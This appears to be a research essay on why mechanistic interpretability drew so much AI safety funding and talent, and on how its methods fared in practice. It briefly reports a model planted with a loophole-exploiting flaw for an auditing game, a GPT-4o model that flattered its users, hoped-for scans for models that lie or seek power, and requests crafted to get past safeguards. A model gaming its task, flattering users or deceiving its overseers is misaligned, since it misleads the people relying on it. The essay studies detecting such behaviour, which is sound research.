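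For the following winter, MATS again reduced interpretability's share, in favour of evaluations and of oversight and control. *MATS mentor selection* explains that the managers now asked advisers to rate prospective mentors, and chose some mentors partly to make the research more diverse. MATS's *Summer 2025* still refers to five tracks, but MATS has since combined interpretability, control, evaluations and several other subjects into one large "empirical" track, so there is no obvious later figure to compare with the earlier percentages.

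The managers of MATS were trying to limit interpretability, so the programme was evidently not the main reason trainees chose the subject. In 2024 they reported that it still attracted more interest from both applicants and mentors than any other track. Nanda, who supervises about eight MATS trainees every six months, told Wiblin that too many people were probably going into interpretability compared with other kinds of alignment research. His view carries some weight because he runs an interpretability team and benefits from a good supply of recruits.

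He gave three reasons for interpretability's popularity. People find the subject fascinating, and he called it "an enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people can't leave alone. Its teaching materials, which include his own guides and the tutorials of the training programme ARENA, are better than those for newer subjects such as AI control. Beginners also need less computing power than they would for most machine-learning research.

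Lists of open problems also made it easier for newcomers to start, since they could pick a question that an expert already thought worth answering. In *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a talk for newcomers, the speaker admitted feeling some pressure to make the subject look cleaner and more promising than it was. Free tools also helped. A trainee in 2024 could download Gemma 2 and a full set of sparse autoencoders for it, look up features on Neuronpedia, and score explanations with code based on OpenAI's.

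It is hard to know how much difference these materials made, because nobody has compared trainees who had the tutorials with similar ones who didn't. Popular subjects also tend to acquire good tutorials because many people want to learn them. The materials could still have kept the field growing once it was popular, since someone who learns interpretability from a guide and joins MATS may later become a mentor and offer places in the same subject.

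Some people in the field have suggested that interpretability also attracts trainees because it qualifies them for very well-paid jobs in machine learning, and that AI companies may support them partly because the companies know how to judge this kind of work and hope to hire the people who do it. Others doubted that DeepMind supported Nanda's trainees even partly to recruit for general AI work. Both could be right, as trainees may think about their careers even if the company supporting them isn't trying to recruit them.

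### Counting the companies' papers

The best-known measure of interpretability's share of safety research is a 2024 count by Delaney and colleagues. It covers papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched paper titles in an online archive for certain words, keeping papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the single category that fitted it best.

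| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller categories | 11 | 14% |

Interpretability came second by a clear margin, with as many papers as robustness and evaluations combined. Anthropic wrote many of the interpretability papers. The text attributes 12 of 17 to the company, but the total is 19, so these figures may come from an earlier version, which left out some papers because of faults in the code. The web summary, IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gives an overall total of 61 papers. If Anthropic wrote 12 to 14 of the 19, OpenAI and DeepMind together published only five to seven interpretability papers in 31 months.

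The count for DeepMind is probably too low. When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared it on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team replied that it missed about half of his team's output. He listed three papers and two substantial blog posts, plus two more papers that would qualify if interpretability were defined as loosely as human feedback. Oscar Delaney answered that most of these had not turned up in either search, and that adding them by hand would be unfair to the other companies. The count also included Anthropic's regular "Circuits Updates", because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but excluded similar posts from DeepMind.

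Adding everything on Conmy's list would bring interpretability to 26 papers, still behind human feedback with 31, and a similar check by someone who worked on human feedback might well have found more papers there too. So interpretability would probably still rank below human feedback under the existing categories. Conmy's other complaint, that "enhancing human feedback" covered almost any paper that mentioned aligning a model after its initial training, is harder to answer. The category includes ordinary training on people's ratings, which companies already used in their products, and debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If those were separate categories, interpretability might well be the largest.

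Companies may also publish some kinds of research more readily than others. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability is relatively safe to publish, whereas a paper on making models robust could help attackers get around the defences. Interpretability could therefore make up a larger share of the published papers than of the research companies actually do.

### Counting conference papers

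Ryan Greenblatt, in the same discussion, thought that safety research outside the laboratories was competitive with the research inside them. A larger count from 2026 covers both. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 and picked out those about AI safety. It identified 2,328 and assigned each to one of 17 subjects.

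Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, or 28%. It had overtaken adversarial robustness in 2023, the year of the first sparse-autoencoder papers on language models. Alignment training was second with 457. But here, too, the result depends on how finely the authors divided the other subjects, as a few combinations show:

| Subjects | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 783 |
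| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training and scalable oversight | 621 |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, so grouping it with robustness is reasonable. Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily judge. Delaney and colleagues put both scalable oversight and alignment training under human feedback. If we do the same, interpretability is slightly ahead of human feedback at the conferences, though it was well behind at the companies.

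The conference count leaves out blog posts, preprints and workshop papers, where much interpretability research appears, so it probably undercounts this research. But the classifier may have raised the total, because it had only abstracts to separate interpretability done for safety from other work on explaining AI, and an author can add a sentence about safety to almost any study of a model's internals.

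The authors also looked for links to known safety organisations and funders, and in 2026 they found them for only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text they could get. They estimated that they had missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the result much. Most of the recent growth in safety papers has therefore come from researchers outside the organisations that safety funders set up or support. The figure covers all safety research, but if it holds for interpretability, far more researchers have taken up the subject than safety grants support.

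### Counting people

A September 2025 headcount lists about 645 people doing technical AI safety research at 70 organisations. The same author estimated about 300 in 2022. The headcount puts each organisation in a single category. Ten organisations, with 122 people (19% of the total), are in the interpretability category. They include Anthropic with 40 people, Goodfire with 29, the non-profit Transluce with 15 and David Bau's university group with 12.

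Sorting whole organisations in this way produces large errors in both directions. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count towards interpretability, although the company had several other research directions. None of DeepMind's 30 or OpenAI's 15 do. The three organisations listed under evaluations have 100 people in total. Reclassifying a quarter of Anthropic's researchers under evaluations would nearly eliminate interpretability's lead, and reclassifying a third would reverse it. The "miscellaneous" category is larger than either of these.

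The author found organisations through web searches and Google's Gemini, and estimated their staff from their websites. The list includes one organisation twice. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and warned that the list would miss people who work on safety at universities without advertising it. These people probably matter more for interpretability than for most safety subjects, because interpretability research doesn't require access to a company's private models.

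By these figures, interpretability had a large share of people and papers. Its share was between a fifth and just over a quarter in the broader counts, and approached half only at MATS in the winter of 2023–24. Human feedback rivalled it as the largest topic among papers, and evaluations rivalled it among staff. Evaluations were also well ahead of it in Open Philanthropy's grants for 2024. From about 2023, interpretability was one of three or four large agendas in alignment research, and it was more prominent at Anthropic and among trainees than at OpenAI or DeepMind.

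## Why interpretability rather than another safety agenda?

Safety funders and AI companies could have put more money and staff into other research, such as making models robust to attack or helping people supervise them. There are six plausible explanations for why they put so much into interpretability. The safety argument may have persuaded funders, or a small network of people may have brought the subject with them wherever they worked. Interpretability also produced results dependably, met few objections and was easy to show off, and companies may have expected to profit from it.

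Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some are hard to separate, since a funder may accept an argument because someone it trusts made it. There are also several decisions to explain, and they were made years apart. Anthropic committed to interpretability by May 2021, Open Philanthropy opened its call for proposals that October, large numbers of trainees were choosing the subject by the winter of 2023–24, and Goodfire raised most of its money in 2026. An explanation of why investors funded Goodfire may therefore depend on events that happened after Anthropic had already committed.

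### The safety argument persuaded funders

If funders chose interpretability because of Olah's argument about the problems that behavioural tests miss, we would expect them to have repeated that argument, funded the kind of interpretability it calls for, and changed their funding when the evidence changed.

The record fits all three predictions. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic both gave versions of the argument as their reason. The 2021 call excluded saliency maps and ordinary probes, although these were far more common, and a funder who simply liked interpretability would have had little reason to be so selective. Open Philanthropy also evidently cared whether the research would work, since by 2025 it was complaining that interpretability rarely beat simpler methods and wanted tests on realistic tasks.

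But the argument better explains why safety funders paid for interpretability at all than why they preferred it to other safety agendas. Open Philanthropy accepted a safety case for all four subjects in its 2021 call, and two of the other three had more recipients than interpretability. Olah wrote the selective requirements himself, so they may reflect his taste as much as the funder's reasoning.

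The detailed arguments may not be what convinces people. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that predicting the future is hard, and that he was most convinced by the much simpler idea that people are probably safer if they understand a thing that could be dangerous. That is a sensible reason to study AI systems, but it is also a reason to test their behaviour.

### The same people kept turning up

Olah did much of the early interpretability research, wrote the safety case for it, drafted Open Philanthropy's interpretability topic and co-founded Anthropic. If people like him drove the choice, interpretability research should start at organizations they join and decline at those they leave. Funding should also tend to go to researchers whom they or the funders already know.

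The strength of the safety argument does not easily explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differed in their work on interpretability, because all three had heard the same arguments and had similar technology. Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team, left in December 2020, and within six months his new company, Anthropic, had made interpretability a public aim. Anthropic then published most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues counted at the three companies. Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, had worked for Olah at Anthropic.

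A second test is how interpretability researchers outside this network fared. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of one such community, in natural language processing. Its members had been analysing neural language models since at least 2016. They launched a workshop, BlackBoxNLP, in 2018, and their field's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. They already used probes and studied individual neurons, sometimes with causal experiments. A funder who wanted language models explained could have started by funding them.

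A second community grew up around the Circuits work. Arguments about existential risk drew in many of its members from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its members shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023, and many language researchers did not know the community was growing. MATS became an important way into it, and charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants. Safety funders read the same forums, so they probably heard more about this community than about BlackBoxNLP.

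The network was not closed, though. Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards went mostly to universities, and by May 2025 its recipients included Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP. By then the network was also much larger than Olah's circle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has nearly 30 authors from 19 organisations. They include Nanda, David Bau, Atticus Geiger and researchers from FAR AI, Leap Labs and Timaeus, all of whom had received Open Philanthropy money either personally or through their organisations. One would expect this overlap whether funders backed their acquaintances or simply backed good researchers.

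In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another grant to Redwood Research, which is a further hint that it was sometimes backing people more than a subject. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie suspected that year that Redwood had stopped doing interpretability. If he was right and the grant came after the change, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund the same organisation for other work.

Olah had influence through his several roles. He helped decide what counted as good interpretability research, and his text, which Bergal and Beckstead openly credited to him, probably affected who applied. But his influence doesn't show that Open Philanthropy included interpretability because of him, since it might have chosen the topic first and then looked for an expert to describe it.

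Olah's roles don't establish his motive either, since he might have written the same text whether he sincerely believed in the research or wanted to promote his own field. Anthropic was not among the recipients listed under interpretability, although a bigger field would give the company more people to hire. Olah had also held much the same views in 2019, before the call or Anthropic existed.

### Small projects that usually worked

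In the text published by Bergal and Beckstead, Olah called studying new features and circuits "comparatively low research risk" and recommended it especially as a starter project. Understanding one feature helps a researcher understand the features connected to it.

If this dependability made interpretability popular, newcomers should favour it, and growth should speed up when the work gets easier. Trainees at MATS did want more interpretability than the managers thought wise, and the number of papers rose quickly from 2023, when sparse autoencoders made the work easier. Beginners need some linear algebra but no advanced mathematics. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda advises them to start with tiny projects of about two weeks and abandon them freely. He also said that short feedback loops motivate him, which other subjects don't always offer.

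This is good evidence about trainees and academics with small budgets, but weaker evidence about funders. Olah's remark was advice to applicants, and Open Philanthropy may have had other reasons for choosing the topic. Anthropic called interpretability "a big, risky bet", so it did not choose the topic for its low risk.

Both descriptions can be right, because researchers can make reliable progress and still end up far from the goal. The largest language models in 2021 were at least two million times the size of the curve circuit. If each researcher could explain one such circuit a month, 1,000 researchers would need almost 170 years to explain one of those models. Olah hoped that regularities in large models, or automation, would shorten the work enormously, but the ease of a first project is little evidence of whether they will.

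There is a risk that researchers choose interpretability because it dependably produces visible progress, even if the answers they need lie elsewhere. But researchers do better work when they can tell whether they are making progress, so this is a legitimate reason to prefer a subject, provided the subject also matters.

### Few people had reason to object

Interpretability may have been acceptable to two different groups. People worried about AI risk could hope that it would speed up AI development less than other research would. Academics could work on it without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

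There is little evidence that funders chose interpretability to avoid speeding up AI progress. A funder with that aim should have been especially wary of human feedback, which makes chatbots more useful, yet Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards had slightly more recipients working on human feedback than on interpretability. Olah expected interpretability to speed up progress somewhat.

Some supporters even present interpretability's ability to improve models as a strength. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that it has already done so, citing new network designs inspired by induction heads among other examples. His group had a grant from a safety funder. Better models may be a good reason for a company to support the research, but not for someone who wants AI development to slow down.

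There is more evidence for the second idea. Most of the papers checked in the 2026 count of safety papers at machine-learning conferences had no identifiable link to safety organisations or funders. Amodei calls interpretability "a natural fit" for academics because it resembles basic science and much of it needs only modest computing power. Academics had also been doing related work for other reasons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 publications on interpretable machine learning for 2024, and most of those researchers presumably didn't need a theory about catastrophe to motivate their work.

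But academic acceptance came too late to explain the original choice. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe language researchers adopting the word "mechanistic" after the safety community had brought attention, students and money to it. In their account, academics joined partly because safety funders had already chosen the subject, so students needed advisors and funders needed researchers to give grants to. They also warn that some of the money could disappear if the alignment community loses interest.

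Potts reports that colleagues are still sceptical of interpretability or dismiss it outright, and he advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety" if it wants to recruit more of them. The connection to safety brought in grants and committed newcomers, but he thinks it now limits the field's appeal.

### Pictures and demonstrations

Interpretability results are easier to show to people than a new method for supervising an AI system. Anyone can look at a feature visualization or see that Golden Gate Claude kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. If this helped draw people to interpretability, they should remember such results as their reason for joining, and interest should rise after the most striking ones.

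Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had heard neural networks were inscrutable and found this depressing, until he came across Olah's work on image models. He thinks interpretability has a disproportionate number of "really flashy" results. He also thinks that several of its researchers are good at marketing, which is a hobby of his too, while most safety researchers are bad at it. AI control, for example, could be presented as a contest of wits with a superhuman schemer, but he thinks its researchers have rarely done this well.

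Publicity also removes the caveats. Nanda assumes that 95% of people who see a research thread on Twitter never read past the first post. Very few of the people who told him they were excited about Golden Gate Claude asked whether a written instruction to the model could have had the same effect, though he suspected it would not have worked quite as well.

The dates limit how much demonstrations can explain. DeepDream was famous in 2015, six years before Open Philanthropy's call. Golden Gate Claude appeared in May 2024, after interpretability had already reached 44% of the research at MATS. Earlier pictures may have attracted those trainees, but nobody seems to have asked them. The evidence that demonstrations helped recruitment is mainly testimony from insiders like Nanda, and there is almost no evidence that demonstrations decided a grant.

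### Commercial advantage

In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations. He gave the example of mortgage lenders, who must by law be able to explain their decisions. This can prevent them from using AI systems that nobody understands. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability start-ups.

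Profit does not explain the original choice well. OpenAI and Google had at least as much to gain as Anthropic did from customers who wanted explanations, but Anthropic committed first and published more. The timing of the spending also fits poorly with demand, since companies had wanted explanations long before 2021. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe explainable AI as a response to demands from companies and researchers, but that field relies heavily on attribution methods, which had little role in the safety case for interpretability. A rejected applicant needs a short reason, such as low income, and it is unclear how a dictionary of millions of features would provide one that a court would accept.

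Amodei also had a reason to stress the commercial benefits, because he was trying to persuade competitors to invest more in interpretability. In his essay, he told those who disliked the idea of Anthropic gaining an advantage that they should invest more too. His statement is good evidence that by 2025 Anthropic hoped to profit from interpretability, but it is little evidence of the company's motives in 2021, when Olah expected it to do only research for the time being.

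Commercial motives matter more for recent growth. Goodfire's investors presumably expect a return. In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic hosted a meeting of academic and industry researchers about the next five years of interpretability, and Potts wrote his essay for that meeting. By then, companies with a commercial interest in the subject were helping to set its research priorities.

### What happened to the other agendas?

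Three other agendas help test these explanations because they had some of the same advantages and, at least in part, the same funders: human feedback (grouped here with scalable oversight), robustness and agent foundations. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded, did much of this work. The entries below are rough judgements.

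| Agenda | Easy first projects | Wide academic interest | Use in products | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Many | Yes | Little before 2025 | Anthropic, trainees |
| Human feedback and scalable oversight | Some | Yes | Immediate for human feedback | Papers from AI companies |
| Robustness | Many | Yes | Yes | Machine-learning conferences |
| Agent foundations | Few | Little | None | Stayed small |

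Agent foundations is the most informative comparison. It had a safety argument that some funders accepted and a close-knit group of researchers to promote it, but it remained small, so persuasion and personal connections were probably not enough to produce a large field. Agent foundations lacked short experiments, and a newcomer could work for months without knowing whether the work was any good. This supports the tractability explanation. However, the rapid progress of neural networks may also have made general theories of ideal agents seem less relevant, which would have favoured interpretability even if both agendas had been equally easy to start.

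Companies had a strong commercial motive to work on human feedback because they could use it in their products straight away, and Delaney and colleagues counted many more company papers on it than on interpretability. But interpretability was more popular at MATS, where product value mattered less. Nanda told Wiblin that few people seemed excited about scalable oversight or adversarial robustness, even though both try to make AI systems safe directly. His impression fits MATS trainees better than it fits the companies.

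Robustness had many of interpretability's practical advantages. Academics accepted it, and a researcher could attack a small model on a modest budget and measure the result. Robustness was the larger subject at the conferences until 2023, and Open Philanthropy clearly favoured it in 2025, so interpretability did not beat it everywhere. But interpretability also had a group of founders at a well-funded company and the promise of explaining what goes on inside a mysterious machine.

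Four agendas are too few to isolate any one cause, because they differed in many ways at once. The comparison also leaves out subjects that never attracted enough people to have a name.

### Is interpretability too popular?

Nanda thinks interpretability is "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other safety research. In his interview with Wiblin, he advised people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected subject. He told 80,000 Hours that a bias towards one field leads to "systematic bad resource allocation". His concern was where additional researchers should go. He didn't recommend large cuts to the field or think the expected value of joining it had fallen much.

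Barez and colleagues likewise list opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. In their example, heavy investment in the field delays the use of behaviour-based safeguards. They regard this as a long-term risk, not a current one.

One argument against worrying about interpretability's popularity is that it may still have too few researchers. Nanda thinks a much larger fraction of AI researchers should work on safety, including on interpretability. He also thinks safety researchers overestimate how easily people can move between subjects, and that he would be much less effective in another field. Some interpretability researchers, possibly including Nanda, would not have worked on safety at all if interpretability had not fascinated them.

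How much this matters depends on what the newcomers would otherwise have done. As an invented example, suppose one more researcher adds 1 unit of value in scalable oversight, 0.7 in interpretability and none outside safety. Suppose also that interpretability attracts 100 people, of whom 40 would otherwise have joined scalable oversight and 60 would not have worked on safety.

value with interpretability: 100 × 0.7 = 70

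value without it: 40 × 1 = 40

The field's popularity is then a clear gain, even though each of the 40 would have been more useful elsewhere. It would be a loss only if more than 70 of the 100 would have joined scalable oversight.

The training programme MATS, however, has a fixed number of places. If it gives one to an interpretability trainee instead of an equally good trainee in scalable oversight, it loses 0.3 units under the same assumptions, whatever the interpretability trainee would otherwise have done. The same applies to a foundation with a fixed budget. Nanda's judgement is therefore a better reason for MATS and the foundations to shift some resources away from interpretability than for anyone to discourage a person who is enthusiastic about it.

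It also relies on his ranking of the subjects, which other researchers could dispute. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would still make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and attackers try harder. The sooner someone expects that to happen, the more people they would put on interpretability.

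### Which explanations have the most support?

Judged on all the decisions together, the explanations rank as follows:

1. People and networks
2. Tractability
3. Persuasion
4. Visibility
5. Acceptability
6. Commercial use

People and networks rank first because we can compare laboratories where the arguments were similar but the people differed. Tractability ranks second because of what trainees chose when their programme's managers wanted them to choose something else. Persuasion is the best documented explanation, but it ranks third because funders also accepted safety arguments for rival subjects. It would probably rank first for the philanthropies alone, since they had no obvious reason to fund this research apart from the safety argument. The order of visibility and acceptability is close to a guess. Commercial use would rank much higher if the question were only about investment since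 2025.

Unpublished records could change this order. Open Philanthropy's files from its 2021 call, including the rejected proposals, would be the most useful. If it funded a much larger share of the interpretability proposals than of those on human feedback, that would suggest either a preference for interpretability or better applicants, and the reviewers' notes might show which. Notes on how the organisation chose its four topics would show whether interpretability was on the list before anyone spoke to Olah.

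At Anthropic, the important documents are the plans from late 2020 and early 2021. If they show that the other founders proposed an interpretability team before knowing Olah would join, his presence would seem less important than it does now, and persuasion more important. Early budgets would show how much staff and computing power the company was willing to give up for the research. Sales plans from that period could make the commercial explanation credible again.

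MATS could ask applicants for their second choice and what first interested them in the subject. Their answers would help separate the effects of tractability and visibility, and would provide real figures to replace the invented 40 and 60 above.

Staff often write grant memos to justify a decision they have already made. Early drafts, disagreements between reviewers and lists of rejected options would therefore be better evidence of what caused the decision than the final memo.

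## Did the results bear out the bet, and how did the laboratories respond?

By early 2025, interpretability had funding, teams and a popular method, and researchers were asking whether it was useful for anything besides interpretability. When Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) directly with a much simpler method, the SAEs performed worse. Interpretability tools did better at Anthropic, where they helped some teams find a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model. By the end of 2026, both companies had shifted their effort from reverse-engineering whole networks towards problems they could work on immediately.

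### Spotting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs without a clear way to tell how well they worked. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a new kind of check. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard safety problems, they should already let researchers do something new, so they tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting whether a chatbot's user wants to do something harmful.

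The simple method was a linear probe. Researchers record a model's activations x₁, x₂ and so on as it reads a request, and train a set of weights w to produce

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + constant

A positive score means "harmful". The SAE probe computes the same kind of sum, but from the strengths of SAE features instead of the activations, and it can use only a few features.

The team had reason to expect the SAE probe to outperform the linear probe. A linear probe can draw on every activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. If most of the harmful examples happened to end with a bracket, the probe might learn to rely on brackets and miss harmful requests without them. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this and cope better with unfamiliar requests.

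The researchers used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and trained the probes on 4,046 requests. Some harmful requests included extra text meant to get around the model's safeguards, and some harmless ones only looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a harmful text contained. The main test used 3,850 requests from other collections, some with disguises that did not appear in the training examples.

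| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, and could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on familiar requests, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations | Significantly worse than the ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar requests |

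Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The last row suggests that the SAEs had discarded information the probe needed. This can happen even when an SAE reconstructs the activations well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one activation represents the topic of a request and another harmful intent, and that a request produces (3, 0.2). An SAE that reconstructs this as (3, 0) loses all the information about intent, yet its squared error is only 0.04, less than half a per cent of the sum of the squared activations, 9.04. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, on a separate study, likewise warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about. Much of the progress of 2023 and 2024 had consisted of lowering that error.

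SAEs helped in one respect, by revealing that the team's harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. This slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on them. Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

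The team gave research on improving SAEs lower priority but kept them as a tool. It did not think its own result was enough to justify this, but other groups had also been disappointed when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and the separate probing study found that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler methods in difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much into SAEs.

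### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, who had earlier worked in David Bau's lab with Open Philanthropy funding, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even a perfect SAE might have lost, because the experiment really tested whether a classifier performs better on new examples when it relies on only a few sensible concepts. He saw no strong reason to have expected that it would.

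Marks defended SAEs, but he wrote that when a method like a linear probe wins, people should conclude that interpretability in general is less necessary than they had thought. He did not count a probe used only to sort requests as interpretability, because the researcher learns nothing from it about how the model works. However, the probe does read the model's activations, and Smith and colleagues expected such probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour using little compute. Their result therefore supports looking inside models but counts against SAEs, the most popular way of doing so.

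Another reader pointed out that the test began with a human concept, harmful intent, and that a model might have its own concept that almost matches it. An SAE could describe the model's concept accurately and still do worse on the test, because the researchers scored the probes against human labels. The reader suggested that SAEs would be better suited to predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

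Neel Nanda replied to Marks that the probing result was only one reason he had changed his mind. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks and had many known faults, and most of their successes seemed niche or contrived. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be this hard to find uses for them. This argument is more persuasive than any single experiment, although Marks thought researchers had shown bad judgement in choosing tasks.

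The two also seemed to disagree about what interpretability is for. Olah's 2021 argument was about problems nobody had thought to test for. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding such problems. He expected most of the value to come from cases where people know what they are worried about but have no examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might tell people what it believes is true, or what it thinks they believe is true. Both habits produce the same answers when people are right, so ordinary training examples may not distinguish them.

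Marks's group had tried a simpler version of this problem, with a classifier that relied on people's gender when reading their biographies. The researchers identified the SAE features related to gender and removed their influence, without using examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks still believed the approach could solve problems that almost no other method could, but he was less confident that it would work in harder cases. One reader doubted that such cases would arise often, since developers could usually put the same effort into collecting better examples.

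### A planted flaw

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was closer to the use Olah had proposed, and resembled the game his team had played at OpenAI. According to Amodei, one team deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Amodei does not report a comparison of similar teams with and without the tools, which would be needed to measure how much the tools helped. Marks, who had worked on the game, later said that semantic search was a good baseline. Semantic search finds documents by their meaning, so an investigator can look for suspicious themes in the training data without knowing the exact words. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

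This alternative works only if the auditor has the training data and the data contains signs of the problem. A developer has its own data, but an outside auditor might not. A problem could also arise from the way a model generalises, in which case no document would describe it. The teams also knew that the model had a flaw, whether or not they used interpretability tools. A real auditor may not know this and would have to decide when to stop looking.

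### A scan by 2027

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement, Amodei published his essay on the urgency of interpretability. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems, and scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable version within five to ten years.

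He also announced that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This sounds close to the scan he described, but five years from the essay would be 2030. The earlier date may have more to do with when Amodei thought people would need the scan. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how they work.

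His optimism rested partly on the auditing game and partly on new research into circuits in language models. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, they could see a "Dallas" feature activate a "Texas" feature, which then combined with "capital" to activate "Austin". They had found only a few such circuits, mostly by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

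Amodei acknowledged that much remained to be done. He thought even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. The 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet would be about 3% of a billion, and the roughly 12 million that were ever active in Anthropic's sample would be closer to 1%. He also acknowledged a gap between this research and practical value, and opposed requiring scans by law because nobody yet knew what the law should specify.

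It will be hard to judge whether Anthropic meets its goal. If researchers plant ten problems in a model and find eight, they have detected most of the planted ones. But nobody knows how many problems a model has picked up by accident, or whether those are as easy to find. Amodei did not define "most" or "reliably", so Anthropic would have some freedom to decide whether it had succeeded.

### The case for giving up on mechanisms

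Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott answered Amodei the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that AI models are complex systems, in which a huge number of weak connections produce behaviour that no small part explains. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought AI researchers should likewise begin with patterns across a whole network.

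They also argued that a leading model is probably too large to summarize without losing something important. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fit in a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If an explanation that short could capture everything important, they suggested, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Summaries also tend to leave out unusual cases, where systems are often most dangerous. For example, "it pays everyone on time" is a good summary of a payroll program that fails on 29 February, but it omits the fault an auditor needs to find.

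This is a strong objection to the idea that a whole model can be explained briefly. It is weaker when the question is narrower, such as why a model gave a particular answer, because the explanation can then ignore most of the network. Olah had hoped for a very long program that people could read in parts, and had never promised a short explanation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited the field's track record. In 2021, researchers thought they saw a pattern in the sentences that strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, and found components whose performance declined when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on such research "roughly nonexistent"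 and recommended spending less on it.

Some of Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples do not belong on the list. Saliency maps had a poor record, but Olah's 2021 requirements had already excluded them. Hendrycks and Hiscott were also promoting an alternative, representation engineering, in which researchers identify and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons. Their article describes using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Like DeepMind's linear probe, this method works on a model's internals. They objected to explaining models from the smallest parts upwards, and funders could accept that objection and still support other research on activations.

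That August, Potts replied to sceptics of the whole field of interpretability. He argued that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up trying to understand living things. Some sceptics held that engineers can make progress without theory, and he answered that deep theories of cause and effect eventually lead to better products. He conceded that present methods might be the wrong ones.

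Potts conceded much more on safety. He thought safety gains had come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. His main example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody identified a circuit or found a warning sign in its activations. Potts, who works in interpretability himself, wrote that he still had no success story to point to.

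### DeepMind lowers its ambitions

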